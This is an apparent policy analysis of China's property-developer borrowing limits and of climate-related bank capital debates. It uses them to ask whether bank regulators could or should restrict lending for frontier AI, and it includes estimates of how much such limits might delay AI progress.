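In December 2020 the central bank and the banking regulator capped the share of each Chinese bank's total lending that could go to property loans of all kinds, and the share that could go to mortgages. The largest banks could have up to 40 per cent of their loans in property and 32.5 per cent in mortgages, according to BOFIT (2021), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Smaller banks had lower ceilings.

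The People's Bank of China's *Notice of PBC and CBIRC on Establishing the Real Estate Loan Concentration* (2020) gave banks two years to comply if they were up to two percentage points over a ceiling on property lending, and four years if they were further over. A bank that failed to comply faced higher capital requirements or higher risk weights on its property loans. American and European supervisors have the same tools, but China used them to enforce a limit on lending to an entire industry.

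Some lending moved between banks. Caixin's *Real Estate Lending Caps Will Stay in Place, Central Bank Says* (2021) reported that some banks stopped offering mortgages from May 2021, while Bank of Ningbo, a smaller lender, increased its mortgages by 46 per cent in six months. But smaller banks had ceilings too, which limited how much of the larger banks' lending they could replace.

### How developers kept borrowing

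Bank loans were never the developers' main source of money. Of the 19.3 trillion yuan they raised in 2020, only 13.8 per cent came from domestic loans, while about half came from buyers' deposits, advance payments and mortgages. Under the presale system, developers sold flats before building them and used the buyers' money to pay for construction.

These official figures leave out unpaid bills. Developers commonly gave suppliers written promises to pay in six to twelve months, which the suppliers could sell for cash or pass on to their own creditors. Evergrande, the world's most indebted developer, owed 829 billion yuan in trade and other payables at the end of 2020, about 43 per cent of its total liabilities.

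The red lines made both practices more attractive because the growth caps covered only interest-bearing debt. Developers also used unconsolidated vehicles, much as Meta does at Hyperion. Within weeks of the August meeting, sources at four developers described a rush to move debt off balance sheets, according to The Daily Star's *China’s property developers seek to dodge new rules with shift of debt*. Regulators responded by demanding more detailed information than the twelve pilot companies had expected.

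Evergrande replaced some of its borrowing with payables in the first half of 2021. It cut its borrowing from about 717 billion to 572 billion yuan, which brought its net debt below its equity. But its payables rose to about 951 billion yuan, and its total liabilities barely changed.

### The fall in building

Evergrande began to miss payments in the summer of 2021. Wang and Yan (2025) report in *Evergrande and Beyond* that the company announced on 3 December that it would be unable to meet its debts. The rating agency Fitch declared it in default days later, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024.

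Other companies defaulted later, including some that had seemed safe. Country Garden, then the country's largest developer, told investors in 2020 that the rules would not be a problem, according to *China's property developers seek to dodge new rules with shift of debt*, a longer version of the same Reuters report. The company's net debt was 58 per cent of its equity, and its cash was 1.9 times its short-term debt. It defaulted in October 2023.

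Property investment fell by roughly 10 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Local governments' income from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. At the height of the boom, land sales had provided over a third of their revenue.

Many families had paid for homes that nobody was building. In the summer of 2022, buyers at more than 300 stalled projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. The Japanese bank Nomura estimated in late 2023 that developers had yet to finish about 20 million homes that buyers had already paid for.

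By then the government had changed direction. In August 2022 it arranged special loans to finish stalled homes. In November it told banks to treat developers' requests for credit more generously, let banks extend existing loans, and gave them more time to meet their ceilings on property lending. In 2024 it began to draw up "whitelists" of projects that banks should support. Banks had approved more than 7 trillion yuan for these projects by October 2025, according to Securities Times (2026). Much of this probably extended or replaced old loans, because total property lending kept falling. It was 51.95 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, according to *Real estate loans fall for third consecutive year, new data shows* (Zhou, 2026).

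State-owned companies also lent money to developers. Shenzhen Metro lent Vanke more than 30 billion yuan during 2025, then capped further loans in November and had to provide another 2.36 billion yuan to keep Vanke from defaulting, according to Caixin's *Beijing Refines Property Crisis Playbook to Contain Systemic Risks* (2026).

### What remains of the limits

The red lines faded before they formally ended. At least three developers stopped reporting their figures around 2023, according to The Edge Singapore. The Star's *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge* (2026) reports that developers' shares jumped in January 2026 after a news outlet run by the housing ministry said the policy had "basically ended". Risky developers must still report their debt ratios, and banks remain reluctant to lend to them, according to MNI's *China’s Property Market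 To Continue Decline Over 2026*.

The ceilings on banks are still in force, though Trivium China's *Regulators relax oversight of banks’ property-related lending* (2026) reported in June that supervisors were quietly enforcing them less strictly. New credit rules in August 2026 kept the ceilings as a tool the central bank can adjust, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026).

The same package restricted presales, a source of money that the red lines had left open to developers. A developer must now finish a building's main structure before selling flats in it, according to Caixin's *China Raises Threshold for New-Home Presales Under New National Standard* (2026). *China Overhauls Real Estate Credit Rules in Shift Away From Presale Model* (Ding, 2026) reports that banks can pay out a presale buyer's mortgage only once construction is complete.

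Removing the limits did not revive the market. The value of home sales in the first seven months of 2026 was 13.1 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the rating agency Dagong (2026).

### How much of the fall the limits caused

Other troubles in China's property market could also explain the fall in building after August 2020. The pandemic closed cities for weeks at a time until the end of 2022, the population began to shrink, and many cities already had more flats than they needed. But the timing suggests that the limits mattered, since home sales reached a record in 2021, the year Evergrande ran out of money.

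Su and colleagues tried to isolate the policy's effect by comparing how developers' finances changed after it with how other companies' did. They used the quarterly accounts of 5,242 listed companies, including 121 developers, from 2017 to 2025. The average developer's short-term bank loans fell by 823 million yuan relative to other companies, a large drop given that such loans averaged about 1.95 billion over the period. Its cash fell by 1.3 billion and its unpaid bills rose by 4.6 billion.

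That comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all companies equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of a slump in demand for homes. Su and colleagues therefore also compared developers that had crossed at least one line with those that had crossed none, since both groups faced the same housing market. Developers over a line lost about 1 billion yuan more in short-term loans, and their unpaid bills rose by 8.7 billion yuan more. The change in long-term loans did not clearly differ between the two groups.

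This is better evidence, though not conclusive. Very few developers had crossed none of the lines, and the others had weaker finances from the start, so a fall in sales would have hurt them more even without the policy. The study also measures loans and bills rather than construction, so it shows that the limits squeezed developers' finances but not how much of the fall in homebuilding the limits caused.

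The damage to suppliers is easier to trace. Companies with a developer among their main customers saw unpaid invoices rise by nearly 10 per cent of sales, and their sales fell by about 19 per cent, relative to similar companies without one. Su and colleagues built a model of the economy in which they cut developers' borrowing limit by 25.9 per cent, the observed fall in developers' bank credit between 2019 and 2022. GDP in the model fell as much as 4.7 per cent below its normal path, and late payment to suppliers accounted for 41 per cent of the total loss. The model treats the whole fall in credit as a tightening of the limit, so its estimates of the policy's impact probably include some of the effects of weak demand.

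Chen and colleagues instead measured how closely each non-property company's shares had moved with those of developers before 2020, giving more weight to developers that had breached more of the borrowing limits. Companies whose shares had followed developers' more closely invested less after the policy and paid more to borrow. By their estimate, these spillovers explain 42 per cent of the fall in investment between late 2020 and autumn 2022, after controls for lockdowns. But shares can move together because both companies depend on Chinese consumers, in which case the estimate would include some effects of a general slowdown.

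Researchers at CUHK Business School found that the policy did reduce the risk of sudden share price crashes, especially at developers above the 70 per cent liabilities line. Share prices could still decline over a long period, however, and the lower crash risk did little to help people waiting for their flats.

### Why the limits worked, and whether they would work on AI companies

The red lines covered a developer's interest-bearing debt from every lender. A loan from an investment fund counted toward the cap just as a bank loan did, so a developer that had reached its cap could not switch to non-bank lenders the way American companies did after 2013.

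Such a cap would restrict borrowing by even the strongest AI companies, because their debt is growing quickly. Meta had $58.75 billion of long-term debt in March 2026. In the green category, it could have added about $8.8 billion over the next year, but it sold $25 billion of bonds in April alone. CoreWeave, whose debt is several times its equity, would cross at least the net debt line and could increase its debt by no more than 10 per cent a year.

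Meta could get around the cap by spending more of its own cash or by using more vehicles like Hyperion's. A regulator could prevent the second only by counting leases and guarantees as debt. A cap on their own debt would have little effect on AI laboratories such as OpenAI, because their suppliers do most of the borrowing.

No American financial regulator has the power to cap an ordinary company's borrowing as China did. The president once had a similar power under the Credit Control Act of 1969, which let him authorise the Federal Reserve to control any kind of credit. Jimmy Carter used it in March 1980, mainly against consumer borrowing. Spending fell so sharply that the Fed removed the controls within about four months. The law lapsed in 1982, so Congress would have to pass a new one to restore the power.

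European authorities often limit how much households can borrow against their homes, but they have mostly limited corporate borrowing by restricting lenders, as France did with its cap on banks' exposures. A European cap on companies' debt would also not cover most of the frontier buildout, which American companies are carrying out in the United States.

China's second advantage was its influence over banks. The state controls the largest ones, and their managers had reason to treat an orange or red rating as an instruction not to lend. American and European banks are mostly private, and may still make loans their supervisors discourage if they expect a profit. The Chinese government stopped banks from lending to developers within months, but even after years of support measures it still had trouble persuading them to start again.

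Developers also depended unusually heavily on loans and presales. A developer that lost its loans soon lost its presales too, because buyers did not want to pay in advance for flats that might never be built. Neoclouds are in a similar position, since an AI laboratory will hesitate to sign a long contract with a supplier that may not finish its data centre. Hyperscalers do not have this problem because their older businesses would keep bringing in money.

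China could apply all of this to its own AI companies, but it is trying to build up its AI industry. Its property limits may even have helped that industry, as BOFIT noted that officials hoped to redirect bank lending from indebted developers to other sectors. The largest Chinese technology companies also have profits to spend and can build abroad. A Caixin cover story of August 2026 described them as driving a data centre boom in Southeast Asia. The property ceilings did not cover loans made by Chinese banks' overseas branches.

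### How a borrowing limit can cause a crisis

The red lines were meant to make developers safer. One developer can become safer by selling property and repaying debt, but if the whole industry does this at once, it can weaken everyone. S&P Global China Ratings (2020) expected from the start that highly indebted developers would have to sell off their stock of property.

The table shows the hypothetical developer selling property valued at 20 billion yuan in its accounts and using the proceeds to repay loans. In the last column, other developers are also selling, which has pushed prices down by 10 per cent.

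| Billion yuan | Before the sale | After a sale at full value | After a sale at 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Land and buildings | 85 | 65 | 58.5 |
| Buyers' advance payments | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Borrowing | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Owed to suppliers and others | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Equity | 18 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Liabilities as a share of assets, without advance payments | 77.5% | 70% | 82% |

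Selling at full value brings the developer exactly to the liabilities line. At the lower price, it repays 18 billion yuan but ends up further over the line than when it started, because the fall in prices also reduced the value of the assets it kept. It has lost almost half of its equity and must now sell even more to comply with the rule.

The losses then spread to suppliers, local governments and finally banks. Cheng (2026), of a Peking University think tank, reported that by May 2026 property loans had become the main source of Chinese banks' bad debts and that small banks were the worst affected, but judged that the banking system could cope.

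Defenders of the policy can argue that the crisis was coming anyway, because developers had borrowed too much to build flats that a shrinking population would not need, and that a few more years of growth would have made the collapse larger. That may be true, though no study can test it. But the argument supports an earlier or gentler limit more than it supports one that 94 per cent of listed developers failed on the day it was announced.

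A similar limit on AI companies would do less direct damage, because the property industry and its suppliers made up at least a quarter of China's economy, while data centres and chip factories were about 1 per cent of America's in mid-2025. The damage would happen in much the same way, though, as neoclouds would sell chips into a falling market and laboratories would delay paying their suppliers.

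A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting only new projects and letting companies refinance the debt on those they had already started. China's rules instead judged developers on all their existing debt, which is why they took effect so quickly. A limit on new projects would still let companies finish several years' worth of data centres already under construction, and companies that expected the limit would rush to start more before it applied.

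## What climate policy shows about using bank rules for other ends

China's regulators could restrain property developers because their government had decided that developers should borrow less. No American or European government has adopted a policy of slowing frontier AI, so a supervisor who restricted AI lending for that purpose would be acting alone. Supervisors can respond if data centre loans look likely to fail, but it is much less clear that they may do so because AI is dangerous. The closest precedent is the dispute over climate change, in which campaigners asked central banks to restrict lending to fossil fuel companies, many of which were creditworthy.

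Concern about bank losses and concern about AI safety can justify restricting different loans. A bank that finances a campus for Microsoft will almost certainly be repaid, even if a laboratory uses the campus to train the most capable model in the world. A struggling neocloud that runs older models for small businesses is far more likely to default but adds little to the danger from AI. A supervisor worried about losses would require banks to hold more capital against the neocloud's loan than against the loan for Microsoft's campus, and one worried about AI safety would do the reverse.

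### Proposals for higher charges on fossil fuel loans

The argument in Europe began in December 2017, when Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke in favour of reducing the capital that banks must hold against environmentally friendly loans. Campaigners preferred to raise capital requirements for polluting loans. In 2020 Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns on financial regulation, proposed a risk weight of 150 per cent for existing fossil fuel lending and 1,250 per cent for loans that finance new production. The Basel Committee later set the same 1,250 per cent weight for Bitcoin.

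ESRB (2022), a note from the EU's systemic risk board, separates two arguments for changing bank capital rules. One is that capital requirements based on past defaults probably miss future losses from floods, droughts or new climate laws. The other is that capital rules could help move the economy away from fossil fuels while there is no global carbon tax. Dafermos and Nikolaidi (2021) discuss the idea alongside other proposals for using finance against climate change, including central bank tools and disclosure.

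In October 2023, the European Banking Authority rejected a special factor in capital requirements for green or polluting loans and recommended improving existing risk measures instead. But EU lawmakers have changed capital rules for other purposes. They reduced the requirements for loans to small businesses in 2014 and for some infrastructure loans in 2020. Studies disagree about whether the 2014 change increased such lending to small businesses.

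### What the ECB and the Bank of England did

*How Should Bank Capital Regulation Respond to Climate Change?* (Oehmke 2024) notes that the ECB and the Bank of England both ran climate stress tests. Neither used the results to set capital requirements directly. In the ECB's 2022 exercise, 41 large banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion, which the ECB thought was too low because the banks had poor data and simple models. The Bank of England ran its exercise in 2021 and 2022, and concluded in 2023 that it did not yet have the evidence to change capital rules for climate risk.

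The ECB has enforced its expectations through ordinary supervision. It told banks to assess which climate risks could cause them material losses, and in November 2025 it announced a €187,650 penalty against the Spanish bank Abanca for missing a deadline. The ECB treated this as poor risk assessment and did not tell Abanca to stop lending to polluters.

Both central banks went further when they spent their own money. The Bank of England began favouring companies with better climate records in its corporate bond purchases in 2021, after the Treasury added climate goals to the Bank's instructions. The ECB did the same from October 2022. A central bank could in principle avoid the bonds of AI companies too, but this would have little effect unless the bank was buying corporate bonds on a large scale.

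### The Federal Reserve's refusal

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, took a much narrower position in a January 2023 speech. He said the Fed should make banks manage the financial risks of climate change, but should not use monetary policy or supervision to promote a greener economy without new legislation (Powell, 2023, *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"*). He promised that the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker". This put him at odds with activists who had pressed central banks to restrict lending to energy companies (AP, 2023).

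Powell argued that elected politicians should make climate policy because it creates winners and losers among companies, industries and regions. Congress lets the Fed set interest rates without political interference because raising them is unpopular, and Powell feared that taking on other goals would weaken the case for that independence.

The political danger of using bank rules for climate policy was already clear in 2022. That year Sarah Bloom Raskin, President Biden's nominee to lead the Fed's bank supervision, withdrew after Senator Joe Manchin opposed her over her views on climate and energy finance. She had criticised the Fed for supporting fossil fuel companies through its emergency lending in 2020.

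The Fed ran a pilot climate exercise with six large banks, without consequences for their capital, and issued principles on climate risk in October 2023. It then retreated from even this limited work. On 17 January 2025 it left the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, saying the group's work had spread to issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate" (Federal Reserve, 2025). The board voted 5–0 with two abstentions (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) left days later (Mayer Brown, 2025). The network expressed regret and noted that it still had 143 members (NGFS, 2025). In October 2025 American regulators also withdrew the climate principles.

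### When a higher capital charge cuts pollution

Even a regulator permitted to pursue climate goals might find capital requirements a poor tool. *Green Capital Requirements* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) models a banking system that lends to clean and polluting companies. According to the journal abstract, the model applies wherever a regulator considers both credit risk and who gets credit, which includes AI.

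Banks in the model have a fixed amount of capital and want to earn as much as possible on it. The most a bank can earn on a loan, per dollar of capital, is:

maximum return = (project's expected profit + deposit insurance subsidy) ÷ (loan × capital requirement)

The subsidy arises because deposit insurance covers depositors' losses if the bank fails, and the bank does not pay the full price of that protection. Banks lend first to the companies that offer the highest return, then move down the list until they run out of capital or worthwhile projects. A small increase in any capital charge hurts the marginal borrowers, the last to get a loan, whichever borrowers the charge targets.

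Suppose polluting and clean companies each want to borrow $60 billion. Polluting projects earn a profit of 3 per cent of the loan and clean projects 2 per cent, and the deposit insurance subsidy is too small to matter. Clean loans always require $10 of capital per $100. The table shows how much banks lend as the capital charge on polluting loans rises.

| Capital per $100 of polluting loans | Banks with $10 billion of capital: polluting loans | Banks with $10 billion: clean loans | Banks with $20 billion of capital: all loans |
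|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| $12 | $60 billion | $28 billion | $120 billion |
| $16 | $25 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |

At the starting capital charge, polluting loans return up to 30 per cent on capital and clean loans 20 per cent, so banks fund every polluting project first. Raising the charge to $12 lowers the top return on polluting loans to 25 per cent, which is still higher than the return on clean loans. Banks make just as many polluting loans, but these now require more capital, which leaves less for clean companies. The small increase therefore cuts clean lending by $12 billion without reducing pollution.

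A charge of $16 lowers the return on polluting loans to 18.75 per cent. Banks then fund all the clean projects first, and polluting loans fall by more than half. But this works only because capital is scarce. Banks with $20 billion of capital have enough to fund every project and do so whichever charge applies.

Oehmke and Opp also simulated a more realistic economy with 20,000 companies of varying profitability, in which banks could raise more capital at a cost. When the capital requirement on loans to polluting companies rose from 15 to 20 per cent, 1,253 companies lost their funding, including 410 clean ones.

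Large American banks in 2026 look closer to the case in the last column of the table, because they have capital to spare. Strong borrowers would then keep their funding despite a modest charge on data centre loans. If a bank ran short of capital, it might cut loans to small businesses before loans to a hyperscaler.

### Why a rule that protects banks may leave the harm outside them

A bank regulator normally tries to prevent losses that reach depositors or taxpayers. If a polluting company becomes riskier, the regulator can require more capital against loans to it, which makes the bank safer even if it keeps lending. The pollution continues, but it mostly harms people with no connection to the bank. A well-capitalised bank could finance a dangerous AI model in the same way.

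A regulator's goals can conflict if it tries to reduce pollution as well as keep banks safe. Oehmke and Opp consider a polluting project so profitable that a bank would finance it even with capital alone. In the example above, such a loan still returns 3 per cent. To keep clean loans more attractive, the regulator may have to set their capital requirement below the level that would make banks safest. Once banks have enough capital to finance most of the polluting projects anyway, the lower requirement prevents too little pollution to justify the added risk, and the best policy is to go back to protecting banks.

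Polluters' access to other lenders makes the problem worse. When a polluter switches from bank loans to bonds, the risk leaves the banks, which is what a regulator concerned only with banks wants, but the switch does nothing to reduce pollution. Hyperscalers could switch to bonds too.

Oehmke and Opp therefore prefer a carbon tax and would leave bank regulators to keep banks sound. A tax makes polluting less profitable no matter who lends the money. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that applied directly to developers, regardless of how they raised money.

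Among many simplifications, the model assumes that each bank specialises in either clean or polluting loans, which makes the deposit insurance subsidy more valuable. *Climate Change and the Macroeconomics of Bank Capital Regulation* (Giovanardi and Kaldorf, 2024) uses a separate model and finds that different capital requirements for different industries are best only when banks do not spread their loans across industries. The largest American banks do spread their loans widely, which weakens the case for a special AI charge on them.

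Capital rules may still help prepare for other policies. Oehmke and Opp describe a government that wants a carbon tax but fears it would ruin banks with large fossil fuel loans. If banks expect the government to back down, they have no reason to reduce those loans, and the tax becomes harder to introduce. A high enough capital requirement solves this problem, because the banks can absorb the losses and the government can introduce the tax.

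A government considering a pause in AI development could face the same difficulty. If American banks had lent heavily against future AI revenue, a sudden pause might cause some of them to fail, so lenders could count on Congress not to impose one. The threat of a pause would be more believable if banks had more capital. But that capital would not protect the life insurers and private funds that hold much of the riskiest AI debt.

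This use of capital rules also requires instructing the regulator to prepare banks for a change in policy, in addition to its ordinary bank-safety mandate. In the model, a regulator concerned only with banks prefers to let them finance polluters, because it knows the government will then abandon the tax and the loans will stay profitable.

### What the law asks of each central bank

Powell contrasted the Fed's mandate with the broader mandates in Europe. The table also lists the institutions' duties as bank supervisors, which matter more for lending limits.

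| Institution | Main aim of monetary policy | Duty to support wider economic policy | Main aim of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment and stable prices | None comparable | Safe and sound banks, and a stable American financial system |
| ECB | Stable prices | Support the EU's general economic policies, if this does not endanger stable prices | Safe and sound banks, and a stable financial system |
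| Bank of England | Stable prices | Support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment, subject to stable prices | Safe and sound firms, with secondary aims of competition, competitiveness and growth |

The European secondary duties helped justify greener bond purchases because both the EU and Britain had adopted climate targets. These duties would be a weaker basis for restraining AI. The EU regulates dangerous uses of AI but also wants more investment in it. The British government announced special zones for data centres in January 2025, so a duty to support government policy would tend to favour construction.

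The ECB's secondary duty comes from the treaty article on monetary policy, while a separate regulation governs its supervision of banks. An ECB supervisor who raised a bank's capital requirement would have to justify the increase on the basis of the bank's risks or the stability of the financial system.

Britain gives elected politicians a clearer way to influence financial stability policy. At least once a year, the Treasury sends the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee a letter that sets out the government's economic policy and can include recommendations. The committee must respond, although financial stability remains its first duty. A government that wanted slower AI development could say so in the letter, and the decision would then at least come from ministers.

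### American limits on singling out an industry

American regulators face a further obstacle, which grew out of a dispute over Operation Choke Point. The Justice Department began this investigation in 2013, looking into banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had earlier published a list of merchants it associated with higher risk that included gun sellers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Lawful businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts to please regulators.

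Republicans in Congress accused the government of using banks to suppress industries it disliked. Defenders replied that the operation targeted fraud, and the FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had played little part in it. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. In a 2019 settlement with payday lenders, the FDIC acknowledged that some of its employees had acted against its policies.

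President Trump cited the episode in an August 2025 executive order. *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will damage a bank's public image, from their guidance and manuals. Banks must base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", and regulators can penalise banks that have broken existing law by refusing customers for political or religious reasons.

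The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) turned much of this into a binding rule that took effect in June 2026. The rule forbids the two agencies from taking action designed to discourage lawful business that they disfavour for political reasons (FDIC, 2026). The agencies rejected the idea that regulators should "pick winners and losers among lawful businesses". They may still act on credit risk, provided it is not a pretext.

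The rule binds the agencies but leaves banks free to make their own choices, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). A bank could therefore decline to finance frontier AI out of concern for its reputation, as long as regulators had not pressed it to. The Fed stopped examining banks for reputation risk in June 2025 and proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

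The exception for credit risk would protect a well-supported capital charge on data centre loans. But companies could more easily call the charge a pretext if an official had said publicly that AI should slow down, and the regulator's legal position would weaken further the more openly it relied on the safety argument.

Another rule, of August 2026, raised the standard of evidence for calling a bank's practice unsafe. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) says the OCC and FDIC can do so only if the practice departs from prudent standards and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A merely possible loss is not enough. Examiners can formally demand changes with somewhat weaker evidence, if they could reasonably expect such harm under foreseeable conditions. The Fed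 did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

A bank might well fail this test if it lent half its capital to one neocloud without checking the neocloud's customers. It would not fail for making a sound loan to Microsoft, even if an examiner thought the resulting model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

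The Financial Stability Oversight Council has also moved away from intervention. In December 2025 its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, pointed out that the law does not define "financial stability". He wanted the council to consider whether regulation weakens growth, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Emphasizes Economic Growth in Bid to Ease Regulation* (2025) quotes a letter in which he wrote, "Economic growth is critical to financial stability."

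According to Black Belt News Network's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says efforts to safeguard the financial system*, Bessent also urged the council's members to ease rules that might discourage experiments with AI. In Senate testimony, Bessent (2026) said that the council's annual report no longer described nearly every major market as a vulnerability. In *Remarks before the US Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Paul Atkins (2025), chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that the new focus "will not displace" the monitoring of stability. A later council could use the same undefined term to take a broader view of AI risk, but Bessent's reading of the term makes restrictions on AI lending unlikely while he chairs the council.

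### Whether an AI catastrophe is a financial risk

Advocates of action can argue that the line between dangerous AI and bad loans is artificial, because an AI system that disabled the payment system or started a war would also cause enormous losses at banks. Financial professionals already take part of this danger seriously. Respondents to the Fed's autumn 2026 survey ranked cyberattacks among the risks with the most severe possible consequences, according to 樊.

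Oehmke and Opp's work gives this argument some support. They mostly assume that no one country's bank regulator can control climate change, because the companies its banks finance produce a small share of world emissions. But if the loans made other borrowers more likely to fail, even a regulator concerned only with banks should require more capital against them, since each bank would ignore the harm its lending caused to other banks. Frontier AI fits this exception better than climate change does, because a few American companies do much of the building.

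An example with invented figures shows how the argument might work. If frontier AI carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would cost banks $1 trillion, their expected loss is $20 billion. A lending restriction that reduced construction by 5 per cent would cut that expected loss by $1 billion, if the danger fell in proportion. The supervisor could compare this saving with the cost of the lost lending.

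Nobody knows whether the 2 per cent figure is right or how much the danger would fall, whereas banks have decades of data on ordinary loan losses. Capital also does little good in the worst cases, because shareholders' money can absorb a wave of defaults by neoclouds but cannot restore a society that has lost control of its AI systems. A capital charge based on such a disaster would have to work by preventing loans, and capital charges are bad at preventing profitable ones.

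### Who should decide which industries get credit

Opponents of action can accept that AI might be catastrophic and still object to bank supervisors deciding whether to restrict it. Supervisors know how to judge whether a borrower will repay but have no special knowledge of whether a model is safe, and voters cannot remove them if they are wrong. A supervisor who restricted AI because it endangered the public would also make it easier for a successor to restrict oil companies, gun makers or abortion clinics on similar grounds.

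American courts might take a similar view. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authority from Congress to make power companies shift away from coal. A bank regulator that used its general powers over capital to slow a trillion-dollar industry would be open to the same challenge.

Supporters can reply that no capital rule is neutral. If risk weights on data centre loans are too low, leaving them alone lets banks keep favouring AI over other borrowers. This is a good reason to measure AI credit risk properly, but it would not justify a charge higher than the likely losses. Lichtenberg reported that seven large companies' leases, contracts and guarantees had grown faster than their debt, which is an ordinary financial reason to look again at the loans that depend on those commitments.

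## Would tighter finance make frontier AI safer?

Even if a supervisor had clear legal authority to restrict AI lending and used it, a plausible restriction would probably delay frontier AI by only a matter of days. It would make frontier AI safer only if building less also reduced the danger. Supporters can make an argument for this that has some truth in every part. Computing power makes models more capable, and companies now need debt to keep adding it. If lenders withdrew, computing capacity would grow more slowly, and safety researchers and governments would have longer to prepare for each new model.

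### How much capability depends on chips and debt

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power that developers used also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the link between the two. It assumes that developers use computing power both to train AI models and to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

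Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of computing power but the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families. Using OpenAI's own forecast that growth in its computing power will slow after about 2028, they projected that AI able to complete month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

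A lasting slowdown in computing growth could therefore delay advances in AI by years. But the model assumes that chips, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms, so AI cannot speed it up by doing the research. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. AI systems that do research need chips too, so computing power still matters, but a given number of chips may now produce faster progress.

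The evidence that companies need outside money is now stronger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by about 23 per cent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and two years later cash flow would cover only about half of spending. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by the middle of 2026, while Microsoft's would not do so until about the third quarter of 2028, so a credit squeeze would hurt Oracle much sooner.

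However, companies can raise outside money without borrowing. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from a case study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because Anthropic can rent computing power from Google and Amazon, while a neocloud has to find a lender.

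### Chips that serve users

A smaller buildout would not necessarily leave less computing power for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. Much of the rest ran social media feeds, image generators and smaller companies' models.

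If a lending restriction cut the world's computing capacity by 2.4 per cent, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep all their capacity by raising their joint share from 20 to 20.5 per cent. They have been able to outbid other users so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the capacity of newly sold chips grew 2.5-fold.

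The laboratories could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and training, and about $2.7 billion on serving users. Training the final versions of its models made up under 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and experiments made up most of the rest.

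Customers provide the revenue that pays for research, so a laboratory cannot neglect them for long, but it could raise prices and serve fewer of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. A laboratory under pressure from investors might instead cut research to serve more paying users, as supporters of a slowdown would hope.

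The leading laboratories will find it harder to take chips from others as their share grows. In Epoch's example, two laboratories start with 20 per cent of the world's capacity, expand a third faster than everyone else, and use about 80 per cent within five years. A limit on total construction would then restrict them almost directly. Financial rules might therefore slow frontier AI more around 2030 than in 2026, but this would help little if the most dangerous models are built before then.

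### An estimate of the delay

Suppose debt funds 40 per cent of spending, regulators can reach half of that debt, they cut lending within their reach by 30 per cent, and other sources replace 60 per cent of the lost money. Spending then falls by 2.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). The delay follows from how quickly capacity grows:

delay in years = −ln(1 − fall in spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

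If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a 2.4 per cent fall delays it by about ten days, and a 30 per cent fall in spending would delay it by nearly five months.

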